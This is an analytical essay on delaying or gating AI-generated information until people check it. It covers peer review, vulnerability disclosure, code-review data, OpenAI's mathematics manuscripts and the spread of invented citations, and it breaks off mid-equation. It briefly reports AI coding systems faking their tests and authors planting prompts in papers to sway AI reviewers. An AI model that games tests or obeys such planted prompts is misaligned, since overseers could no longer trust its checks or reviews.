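# Delays and human approval before AI-generated information is spread

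## What delays and approval gates are, and the argument for them

Generative AI systems write text, computer code and mathematical proofs far faster than people can check them. One proposed remedy is to withhold finished AI-generated information from its audience, either for a fixed period or until a person approves it, while people check whether it is right. Any rule of this kind is a *hold*. Few writers have studied holds on AI output, so most of the evidence comes from comparable practices, such as peer review and the disclosure of software flaws.

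Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise new research for patients on its public health site. In a new trial, a drug lowered blood pressure over twelve weeks in adults under 70. Within a few seconds, the model writes four readable paragraphs that tell patients the drug prevents strokes, which the trial did not measure, and leave out the age limit. Such faults are ordinary, and *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI tools across the research process, warns that AI-made slides, videos and social media summaries can overstate a paper's claims or omit its limitations.

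Somebody now has to compare the summary with the trial. This is *validation*, which means checking a claim against evidence, sources, proof or a repeat of the experiment. Correcting the punctuation doesn't count. Here, the checker has to read the paper to find out what the researchers measured and in whom, and notice that the results don't mention strokes. Suppose this takes a pharmacist half an hour, and the hospital can spare one pharmacist for two hours a day. The site's *validation capacity* is then four summaries a day. If the model writes forty in a day, the other thirty-six join a *backlog*.

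Without a hold, the summary goes live as soon as the model finishes it. A *latency floor* is a minimum time between production and release, whether or not anyone checks the item in between. Under a 24-hour floor, a summary finished at nine on Monday goes live at nine on Tuesday. An *approval gate* holds information until an authorised person approves its release. Under a gate, the same summary goes live when the pharmacist approves it, however long that takes. A site can also use both, so that a summary goes live only after a day has passed and the pharmacist has approved it.

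A gate needs an *expiry rule* for items that nobody has reviewed. When a summary has waited two weeks, the site can publish it, reject it or keep it waiting, and on a busy site this choice can matter more than the gate itself. If the site publishes unread summaries after two weeks, the gate only delays the ones the pharmacist didn't reach. If it deletes them, it may reject good summaries just because there were too few pharmacists to read them. If it keeps them waiting, it holds back accurate summaries along with false ones.

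Rate limits and labels resemble holds but work differently. A *rate limit* caps how many items a source may submit or release in a given period. A limit of four summaries a day would suit the pharmacist, but on its own it would let each one go live immediately, unread. A label also lets the item through, and leaves readers to decide how much to discount it. A label about an item's origin tells them little about whether it is true. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) describes a false emergency claim about a bridge collapse in Chongqing that did harm even though it was explicitly labelled as AI-generated. A label about how an item was checked is more relevant, and *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) says that recording each claim's conditions, origin and validation status takes fewer resources than any other defence against errors that other systems will reuse.

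Another approach is post-publication correction, which means releasing material first and fixing errors later. OpenAI did this after publishing 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. The next day, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, it withdrew three of them over a sign error that broke an argument in one and affected two related papers, and it revised 14 others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, argues in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) that OpenAI should first have announced the manuscripts verified in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. That would in effect have delayed the unverified ones.

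### Three purposes of a hold

The hospital holds its summary because nobody yet knows whether it is right. People also hold back information they already believe, either to let others prepare for it or because they think it too dangerous to spread. The proposal to delay AI output is mainly about finding out what is true, so evidence about delays that serve the other two purposes only partly applies.

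Software security offers an example of a delay that gives people time to prepare. The AI company Anthropic uses its Claude models to search for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in programs that an attacker could exploit. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic tells a program's maintainers about a flaw privately before it tells the public. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, it aims to go public after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high-severity and after 45 days otherwise, or once a patch is out if that comes sooner. Earlier reports have a 90-day deadline. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and still publish at the deadline.

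The deadline sets a maximum delay. When it expires, the flaw is disclosed, so a maintainer cannot keep a real flaw secret by ignoring it. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. This second wait is a latency floor, meaning a minimum delay.

The same policy has an approval gate, since a human security researcher generally confirms each finding before a report goes out. It also has a loose rate limit, because Anthropic tries to agree a pace with a project before sending it large volumes. On its public dashboard for 2 November 2026, Anthropic counted 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376, and it named human review as the step that limits the rate of disclosure. Of the 5,087 reports that had reached maintainers, 3,225 (nearly two thirds) had gone to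 them directly, without the outside firms' check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unfiltered findings. Anthropic warns that these direct reports may contain false positives. The delay before public disclosure still applied to them, so there was still time to prepare.

The usual precedent for delaying dangerous knowledge is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019, starting with smaller versions. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) explains that staging might keep the software from malicious users and would give policymakers time to think. It also gives the objections that staging delays benefits along with harms and makes it harder for independent researchers to evaluate a model they don't fully have. The last objection applies to the hospital too, because a hold that keeps a summary from the public also keeps it from any outside cardiologist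 who would have spotted the mistake.

The three purposes differ in what should happen after a check succeeds. A confirmed medical summary should go out at once, while a confirmed software flaw should wait for its patch. Confirmation that a dangerous recipe works is a reason to withhold it for longer.

### Where the proposal comes from

*Epistemic Destabilization* (Singh, 2025), a paper for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, uses the phrase "context-specific latency floors". Bhavneet Singh, of an independent research lab in New Delhi, starts from institutions that people usually criticise for being slow. Scientific papers wait for peer review, policies go through rounds of consensus-building, school curricula change only when boards and committees agree, and precedent slows the courts. Singh regards this slowness as part of the design and writes that it "has historically functioned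 as a safety feature", because delay gave people a chance to check claims before they spread.

Generative AI removes the delay without adding reviewers, a mismatch that Singh expresses as a difference between two growth rates. Overloaded reviewers then rely on surface signs like fluent prose and correct format. Singh's example from law is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which lawyers filed a brief citing cases that did not exist, and the citations passed the initial checks.

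One weakness in the historical part of this argument is that it doesn't separate the effect of delay from the effect of human review. In each of Singh's four fields, the delay involves reviewers, signatories, boards or judges. A paper spends six months at a journal partly because somebody has to read it, and the reading may have provided all of the protection. Singh's wording allows for this, since it describes claims that people *could* have checked without saying that anyone did. A latency floor imposes the delay without requiring anybody to read. Singh's paper can't settle the matter, because it analyses no new data and rests the claim on works in the history and sociology of science, with no measured comparison of slow and fast systems.

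Singh does not press for delays either. Singh mentions latency floors once, in the conclusion's list of adjustments that readers might test, without defining them or suggesting how long they should be. Singh also asks for solid empirical findings before anyone draws prescriptions from the framework, and worries about interventions that overreach or invite misuse. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the paper as recommending delays.

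Others support deliberate slowness for different reasons. In *Navigating the New Landscape of Knowledge in the Age of Generative AI*, Nguyen and Vuong (2025) call for stronger validation frameworks because AI systems have no filter comparable to scholarly publishing's ability to reject a paper. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* defines beneficial friction as speed bumps that an organisation deliberately adds to its work with generative AI. Research scientist Renée Richardson Gosline's reason for adding them is that people fixate on AI-generated content even when they know it may be wrong.

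*Interrupting the Chain* (2026) suggests adding friction for readers instead, including a short compulsory pause before they can move on. Participants in its study judged whether items were true, and they were right 74.1% of the time when they took longer than 34 seconds, against 67.3% when they were quicker. But they chose their own pace, so careful people may have been both slower and more accurate, and the paper describes the result as exploratory. The result also concerns seconds of attention, which is quite different from holding an item for a day.

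*Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) gives the fullest account of a gate. It uses "verification debt" to mean the checking still undone on a claim that people have already started to build on. An unchecked idea can sit harmlessly in a research project as long as everyone can see that it is provisional, but it creates debt once a later claim or decision rests on it. The paper proposes mapping which claims in a project depend on which, and placing "decision gates" where a mistake would have serious consequences. AI may help draw the map, but people decide what counts as verified. In one example, an AI system proposes a claim, a researcher schedules a test of it, and the gate stays closed until someone has run the test.

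These gates differ from the hospital's in two ways. They control what a research team may rely on, not what the public may see. A team can also pass a gate with checks unfinished if an accountable person explicitly accepts what remains unchecked. Celik and Al-Hashimi allow this because checking everything would halt research. An approval can therefore record someone's decision to take a risk, even if nothing was validated.

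Mathematicians have complained most strongly about haste, but they have not asked for a fixed wait. In September 2026, after OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion, 25 winners of the Fields Medal signed a declaration of protest. They wrote that the processes that lead to understanding "invariably take time" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*). Yet Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, regretted that the signatories had skipped a wider consultation because the matter was urgent.

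Later that month an independent panel of mathematicians, drawing on more than 600 survey replies, published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The panel wants AI companies to release significant results "as soon as possible". Before release, it says, companies should search the literature, write the proofs readably and formalise them (put them in a form that a computer can check) as far as they can. Where formalising would cause "unacceptable delays", they should publish anyway and state how far they got.

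### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case for holding AI-generated information back runs like this:

1. AI systems produce claims faster than people can check them.
2. Errors that spread unchecked are costly to undo.
3. Holding a claim back gets it properly checked.
4. The errors stopped are worth more than the delay to true claims.

If all four are true of a class of claims, those claims should wait. The first two describe a problem, but they support hiring more reviewers or capping output as much as they support a hold. Both are somewhat plausible. Scientific American reported that mathematics journal editors already receive more AI proofs than they can vet. In The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*, Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, warns that wrong AI drafts take little effort to produce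 and that their errors are likely to spread as new results build on them.

The case for holds in particular depends on premise 3, but premise 1 weakens it. If people can't keep up with the flow of claims, a held claim may leave the queue without anyone having examined it. A latency floor works only if somebody uses the time to check the claim, and an approval gate works only if the approver would notice a mistake. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes human review as organisations' favoured way to keep up the appearance of responsibility when each case would need individual attention.

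*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) responds to the objection that requiring human approval of every output would cancel the gains from AI. It proposes tiers in which experts validate the high-stakes items and the rest are labeled "unvalidated". One engineer's check can then serve the 99 colleagues who would otherwise each have to judge the same output. This seems right, but it supports holding back only a small share of items and labeling the rest. The paper models its tiers on Wikipedia, where only 0.1% of articles get the most rigorous review and readers can see the others in the meantime.

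Premise 4 depends on how many of the held claims were true. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the software flaws they reviewed for Anthropic, so about 94 of every 100 reported flaws were real and had to wait while reviewers removed the other six. The firms may have erred in some cases, and their count of real flaws includes some that others had already reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix. A hospital whose model gets one summary in three wrong would delay only two correct summaries for each wrong one.

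## Whether AI output is outrunning the capacity to check it

The first premise is that AI systems produce claims faster than people can check them. Testing it requires knowing how many items arrive and how many of them reviewers can properly check, both for the same place and period. The second number is much harder to get because the record of an approval looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the paper.

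### Singh's equations

Singh's paper analyses no data, but its formal model defines the quantities that somebody would need to measure. Output, V, is the rate at which new items such as journal submissions, court briefs or student essays enter a field. Checking capacity, C, is how much real evaluation reviewers can do in the same period, which Singh distinguishes from how many reviewers there are. The "resilience gradient" R compares how fast the two are changing:

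R = dC/dt − dV/dt

Here dC/dt is the growth of capacity and dV/dt is the growth of output. R is negative when output grows faster than capacity, and Singh treats a long run of negative values as a sign that checking is heading for failure. For a journal or conference, a long run means three or four quarters in a row.

A backlog depends on the levels of output and checking capacity, but R measures only their growth. If a journal's reviewers can check 200 papers a week and 100 arrive, and submissions rise by two a week while capacity stays the same, R is −2. No backlog can form until submissions pass 200 a week, which takes 50 weeks. By then R has been negative for nearly a year, long enough to set off Singh's alarm even though no papers have piled up.

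R can also miss a real backlog, which is worse. Suppose 300 papers arrive every week, reviewers can check 200, and neither number changes. R is zero, and Singh says an R of zero or more would count as grounds for rejecting the model. Yet the pile of unchecked papers grows by 100 a week and reaches 5,200 after a year. Once a backlog exists, it grows at the rate V − C, and R shows only whether that growth is speeding up or slowing down. R could still serve as an early warning, since it correctly points to trouble ahead in the first example, but predicting when the trouble would start requires knowing V and C themselves.

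Singh's second equation describes tired reviewers:

F = L / (A × Q)

F is fatigue. A is attention, roughly the time a reviewer gives each item, and Q is how finely reviewers distinguish between items. L is load, which Singh unusually defines as the amount of AI-written or template material that people keep reusing, such as a machine-made list of references that one author copies from another. When F passes a threshold, which Singh would set for each field from that field's own history, reviewers fall back on surface signs.

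Part of this is sensible, since F doubles if reviewers spend half as long on each paper. But F would be difficult to measure. Singh suggests estimating Q from both the variety among reviews and the agreement among reviewers, and one will often fall when the other rises. Several of the suggested measures of L are proportions, such as the share of submissions with synthetic citations. If a journal received ten times as many papers with the same mix, that share would not change, and F would rise only if reviewers gave each paper less time.

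A third, optional equation has its signs the wrong way round:

S = αL − β(A × Q)

The weights α and β are positive numbers. Singh reads an S of zero or more as healthy filtering and a negative S as a sign that reviewers are amplifying noise. But S rises with load and falls when reviewers pay more attention. With both weights set to 1, an overwhelmed journal with L = 10 and A × Q = 4 gets an S of 6 and passes, although its fatigue score is 2.5. A comfortable journal with L = 4 and A × Q = 10 has a fatigue score of only 0.4, but it fails because its S is −6.

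This looks like a slip that swapping the signs would fix. The corrected S is positive exactly when F is below β/α, so it adds no information beyond F. Singh says the diagnostics don't need S, which limits the effect of the error. However, one of the paper's five proposed tests requires official review systems to keep S at zero or above, and with S as originally written, the most overloaded systems would pass most easily.

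Singh cites arXiv's monthly submission counts (arXiv is a site where researchers post papers before peer review), a fact sheet from the 2024 machine-learning conference ICLR, and a 2018 report on peer review as evidence that reviewers are under strain, but gives no figures from them. Submission counts measure only V. They are evidence about premise 1 only if compared with the number of qualified reviewers and the hours each can spare. The 2018 report also predates the generative AI boom.

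Figures for production are easier to find than figures for checking. *AI for Auto-Research* describes two systems, The AI Scientist, which wrote complete research papers for about $15 each, and FARS, which produced 100 papers in 228 hours. The guide concludes that AI generates research faster than anyone can verify it, at every stage from the first idea to the publicity. That is plausible, but these figures don't measure how long a competent referee would need to check a paper.

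### Software, where both numbers exist

Software teams record both what they produce and who reviews it. A programmer who wants to change shared code usually opens a *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues can comment on before anyone merges it into the product. If a colleague must approve the merge, the review is an approval gate. Evidence from these reviews applies only partly to claims that the public reads, because the reviews are meant to protect a codebase.

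*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized business-software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
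| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| All pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose 2.09-fold, but AI probably caused only part of this. The researchers compared developers before and after they adopted the tools, and with colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate of AI's effect was a 1.46-fold rise. For premise 1, the cause matters less than the gap between the second and third rows, which show that output tripled while the pool of reviewers grew by half.

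Stanford Law School calls this relationship "accountability elasticity", meaning how much an institution's capacity to examine and correct its work grows as the amount of work grows. It is a better guide here than Singh's R because it compares growth in checking with growth in output. At this company, output rose 210% while the number of reviewers rose 50%.

The company kept up mostly by moving review to AI tools, although changes took longer to get through and people reviewed more of them in total. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, as before, and approved about twice as many without comment. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. If the shares in the table start from the same baseline as the volumes, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, because 11% of the old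 total became 32% of a total three times as large. Approval requirements may become less strict under this kind of pressure, and anyone who looked only for a backlog would miss that.

The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues call this "essentially flat", but the share of changes left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. Merge rates are a poor test of whether the code got worse, since lenient reviewers merge bad code too. Reverts, in which a team undoes a change it has already merged, are more informative, and their share of all pull requests fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same place than to open a new feature.

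The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reverts and quick fixes don't capture hidden defects, outages or code that will be hard to maintain. They studied one company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so they regard its gains as an upper bound.

These results are awkward for supporters of human gates. Human checking fell behind output at this company, as expected under premise 1, and the share of changes that no person reviewed nearly tripled, yet no obvious problems followed. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or perhaps people hadn't been catching much. There may also be errors in the product that nobody has noticed yet. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

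Studies of open-source software also point to thin review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. Newcomers' AI-assisted changes went through faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members, while the reverse was true of purely human work. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found more code and fewer human review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects. The second finding is weaker evidence of thin review than it seems, because comments per line would also fall if AI tools just wrote longer code.

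The capacity to check AI output may also shrink, because the same reviewers get through fewer items if each one takes longer to check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-written code than human-written code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

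Reviewers may also lose skill. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code than those who didn't. Reviewers need those skills. The participants were learning something new, however, and an engineer with twenty years' experience might not lose much. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight well before AI writes anything too difficult for experts to follow.

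### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

The difficulty of checking AI output showed up on a small scale in February 2026, when eleven mathematicians set ten research-level problems for AI systems in a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of answers to such problems "is hard to establish without expert review". When the organisers released the results, Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that it was too soon to say conclusively how many of the ten problems AI had solved without human help.

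Eight months later, OpenAI published the 722 manuscripts at once. They cover 372 families of related results, and OpenAI produced them by giving its model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A typical result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

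Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a machine-checkable Lean proof. An OpenAI representative put the share published without full verification at about 50%, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. If each family has one main result, around 200 main results reached mathematicians without a complete machine check.

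OpenAI withdrew or revised 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts within a day. That figure counts only the faults found in the first day, and some of the revisions were minor, so it is not an error rate.

Accounts differ on who found the sign error behind the three withdrawals. Fakti.bg reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit discovered the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. If OpenAI's own staff found the error a day after release, they could have caught it during a short hold, provided they ran the same audit then. If outsiders found it, a hold would have kept the manuscripts from the people who spotted the mistake.

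Much of what outside mathematicians have reported since is about how hard the manuscripts are to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. A colleague of Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive, and noticed that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the results without Lean proofs. These are impressions from a handful of readers. A systematic audit of a random sample would be far more informative, and fifty manuscripts might be enough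 to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 20% one.

OpenAI was more cautious with part of its next batch. On 26 October it announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists studies it, and the committee wants "to be convinced that it is correct" before release. This approval step takes up the time of five eminent people for one result.

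Another group is examining a second result from that day, a claimed disproof of a well-known conjecture about how fast computers can solve certain logic problems. The proof is already public, along with a Lean version. Group member Ryan Williams of MIT said that its members would not be paid for the work, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*. The group also stressed that taking part did not mean certifying the result. This kind of checking depends on the goodwill of a few busy experts, and it seems unlikely to keep pace with a model that takes three hours per result.

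### AI as a checker

So far, C has mostly meant human effort. But AI can raise C as well as V, and the case for this is strong in mathematics. OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to find its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify it, Mint reports. On those figures, checking took about a fifth as long as discovery. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, on results from August 2026, says that the model formalised all ten arguments in Lean.

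Letting an author check its own work is normally a bad idea. Lean avoids this problem because the program that checks each step is separate from the model that wrote it, and rejects false steps no matter who proposed them. If every AI-generated proof were written in Lean, premise 1 would be false for checking whether the logic holds.

A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof with the accompanying paper and found that they didn't correspond. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Mathematicians can therefore probably rely on the conclusion, but if they borrow a technique from the paper, they are using an argument that the Lean code doesn't verify.

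Lean also doesn't check who had an idea first. Experts who read the paper on the August results told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it, which took knowledge of the literature to notice.

Automated tests do a similar job for software. A test runs the code on a known case and compares the result with the right answer. A team can run thousands of tests on every change, but tests find only the faults that somebody thought to test for. *AI for Auto-Research* points out that generated code can run without raising an error while implementing the wrong algorithm. When the same AI system writes both the code and its tests, it may misunderstand the task in the same way twice. It may also fake the tests, which Bodkin and colleagues list among the known misbehaviours of AI coding systems.

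AI reviewers are the most flexible option, since they can comment on anything a person can read. They are also the hardest to trust, because they have no equivalent of Lean's separate checking program. According to *AI for Auto-Research*, their reviews can be coherent but too lenient, and can be manipulated. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that prompts meant for AI reviewers have turned up in published papers, so some authors have evidently tried to manipulate them.

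He and colleagues say that researchers are only beginning to evaluate AI reviewers. At the company they studied, AI tools reviewed 84% of changes, but the data don't show how many errors the tools missed. Measuring this would require a set of items with known errors, ideally the kind that AI systems make, and a count of how many the reviewer flags. The set would also need items without errors, to show whether the reviewer can tell the two apart or flags everything.

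Lee tried using GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model, to review one of the more spectacular results in the October release. According to her article, as relayed in 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), the model's reply described the result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. The reply may have been right, or the older model may have failed to follow a newer one's correct argument. It takes an expert to determine which, and the AI review was supposed to save experts' time.

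### Where the premise holds

How far premise 1 is true depends largely on whether a field has a machine-run check that people have good reason to trust. Formalised mathematics has one in Lean. Requiring Lean to accept a proof before it is spread might delay a result by days, judging by the 17 hours for Navier–Stokes, and would leave experts free to ask whether the formal statement matches the paper and whether the idea is new. For mathematics without Lean proofs, the premise seems plainly true. Experts could not promptly settle ten problems in February, and in October they received around 200 unformalised results in one day.

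In software, AI output has outrun careful human review, at least at the one company with good figures. It is unclear whether it has outrun human and automated checking combined, because nobody knows how much the automated checks catch.

Ordinary prose is harder to check than either. No program can certify that a legal brief describes a precedent fairly or that a hospital's summary matches the trial behind it. An AI reviewer could compare the summary with the trial and flag the missing age limit. But until someone measures how often it misses such errors, the hospital can't tell which summaries are safe to publish without the pharmacist's half-hour check.

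## Whether errors can be undone once they have spread

The second premise is that errors that spread unchecked are hard to undo. If that is false, the hospital could publish every summary immediately and fix the bad ones later. How hard an error is to undo depends on where its copies end up and what people do before the correction arrives.

### How one error travels

Suppose the hospital releases its summary of the blood-pressure trial to patients with no hold, and the summary includes the false claim that the drug prevents strokes. The next day, a pharmacy chain pastes the summary into its email newsletter. A week later, a patients' charity prints a leaflet repeating the claim and citing the hospital, and a student's essay cites the leaflet. An AI search tool that finds the claim on three websites may present it as well supported, although all three took it from one summary. Months later,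 a company collects web pages to train a new language model, and the claim goes into the training data.

In the third week, a cardiologist complains and the hospital corrects its page. Later visitors see the right version, and search engines update their copies when they next visit. But the newsletter is already in thousands of inboxes, the charity doesn't know that its source has changed, and the essay cites the leaflet rather than the hospital. The hospital can't warn the people who copied the paragraph because it has no list of them. A correction reaches only the copies that are still linked to the original, or whose owners somebody can find.

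Real cases match several of these steps. Eldar Haber's *The Invisible Ripple Effect* (2026), a law journal article on how AI errors spread among professionals, describes personal-finance articles that the news site CNET produced with AI. CNET later corrected mathematical errors in the articles, but its sister site Bankrate had carried the errors too. Fifteen Gannett newspapers published AI-written sports reports with placeholder text still in them, because the newsrooms all took the same feed without checking it.

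AI search answers have also reached court. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior British prosecutor who cited a case that doesn't exist. The newspaper understands that the case came from an AI response to an internet search. The AI apparently invented the case rather than repeating somebody else's mistake.

### Invented citations

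Invented citations are the easiest errors to trace, since anyone can look up whether the cited work exists. Haber describes two cases. In May 2025, the White House's Make America Healthy Again Commission published a report with fabricated sources that probably came from generative AI. Officials first called these "formatting issues", but a revised version followed. In the other case, the journal *PLOS ONE* retracted an article after finding 18 references that it could not verify and that probably came from ChatGPT.

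For court filings, Haber relies on a database by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, which listed 979 cases in March 2026. Haber describes these as filings by attorneys, but the database also includes filings by people who represented themselves. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) gives a later total of 1,600, from 35 countries.

Haber argues that errors gain authority as people reuse them. If a lawyer copies an invented precedent from an old brief and a judge repeats it in an opinion, the next lawyer can cite the judge. Haber also thinks AI errors are more likely than human ones to seem independently confirmed. Two lawyers who misread a statute will probably misread it differently, while two who ask the same model the same question may get the same invented case.

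Some evidence for this comes from programming. Haber cites a study of 576,000 AI-written code samples, in which models recommended software packages that don't exist. When the researchers repeated their queries, the models consistently produced 43% of the invented names again. It isn't clear whether models repeat invented legal cases as reliably.

The main weakness of Haber's account is that somebody caught most of the errors it describes. Haber concedes this in a footnote and replies that an error nobody detects leaves no record. That is fair, but it means the examples can't show how often an invented citation becomes accepted knowledge. Haber also doesn't propose a way to trace the spread. A modest test would be to search for later papers that cite any of the 18 references from the *PLOS ONE* article.

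There is better evidence that invented references are entering the published record. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all the papers from 2024 and 2025 at three leading conferences on language processing. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one invented reference, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed only 30 invented references in computing education, in 14 papers, but the number at one conference rose from 3 to 17 in a year. All of these papers had passed peer review, which is a form of human approval.

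Once a paper with an invented citation is published, citation databases can create an entry for the nonexistent work. *GhostCite* (2026) calls these entries "phantom nodes". A researcher who finds one has apparent evidence that the work is real. According to *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), invented citations spread through bibliographic sources that researchers and AI systems treat as factual. Deleting the citation from the original paper wouldn't necessarily remove the database entry.

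### How far corrections reach

Researchers often go on citing a paper after a journal has retracted it, or formally withdrawn it. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* found that 462 of 515 retracted articles (about 90%) were cited after retraction. The median time to retraction was more than two years. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* covers 408 retracted documents with 5,693 citations between them, 47.2% of which came at least a year after the retraction. Thirteen of the documents had over 100 citations each.

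These figures probably overstate the harm. Some authors cite a retracted paper to criticise it, and others had finished writing before the notice appeared. The figures also don't show how many citations the same papers would have received without a retraction, so retraction may have prevented many. About 81% of the retractions in tumour research involved misconduct, which people may detect and handle differently from an unintentional AI error.

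The later a correction comes, the less it can achieve. *Retractions of publications in radiomics* lists a 2021 paper that had already received 43 of its 51 citations when its journal retracted it in 2025. Even if every researcher had heeded the notice, it would have prevented only eight citations, and an earlier notice could have prevented many more.

Many faults never get a formal correction. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* cites a 2023 study of more than 17,000 publications that readers had reported on PubPeer, a website for criticising published papers. Only 21.5% had received corrections, though some of the complaints were presumably wrong. *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* lists practical reasons why retracted papers stay in use, including unclear marking and hard-to-find notices. Better databases could fix some of these problems.

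Corrections come much faster on social media, but errors also spread much faster there. On X, users can write Community Notes, which appear under a misleading post once enough other users rate them helpful. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts. The median first note came 10.4 hours after the post, and voting took another 7.2 hours. 87.9% of the notes never received enough votes for a verdict.

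*Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that over 99% of misleading posts had a fact-checking reply before anyone wrote the first Community Note. But 79% of the comparison posts, which never attracted a note, also had such a reply within two hours, so readers can't infer much from one about whether a post is false.

Evidence on the notes' effects is mixed. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that a note cut the later growth in reposts by about 55% for right-leaning posts and 42% for left-leaning ones. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites two studies by the same team. The first found a 61% reduction in spread, while the later one found no effect on engagement.

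Even an effective note can't undo reposts that have already happened. Suppose a post would get 1,000 reposts without a note, and a note halves the number that would follow it. A note added after 200 reposts would prevent 400, while one added after 800 would prevent 100.

*Misinformation Mitigation under Differential Propagation Rates and Temporal Penalties* (Simpson, Hashemi and Lakshmanan, 2022) uses a stricter version of this idea. In its model, each reader has a short window before deciding what to believe, and a correction that arrives after that window gets no credit. This is an assumption rather than a finding, and it seems too pessimistic about beliefs, since people sometimes change their minds. It is more realistic for decisions that people can't take back.

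### Errors that return through retraining

In the hospital example, the false claim eventually enters a new model's training data. The model could repeat it to people who never saw the summary, and their writing could then go into the training data for the next model.

Early experiments on this loop looked at the overall quality of models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) trained successive language models on the output of earlier ones. The models lost rare content first and deteriorated badly over the generations, an effect the researchers called model collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that collapse depended on each generation's synthetic text replacing the older data. When synthetic text accumulated alongside the original human text, the models' error stayed within bounds. Developers can keep their old data, so collapse now looks avoidable. But a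 model that avoids collapse can still repeat individual false claims, such as one about strokes.

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, study how errors persist when people and AI systems learn from each other. Their model has two channels. Errors spread through a social network, with AI as one of the sources, and AI systems then retrain on what society produces. If *e* is society's average error and *q* is the AI's error, one round of the model works like this:

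next e = m × e + n × q

next q = γ × q + (1 − γ) × e
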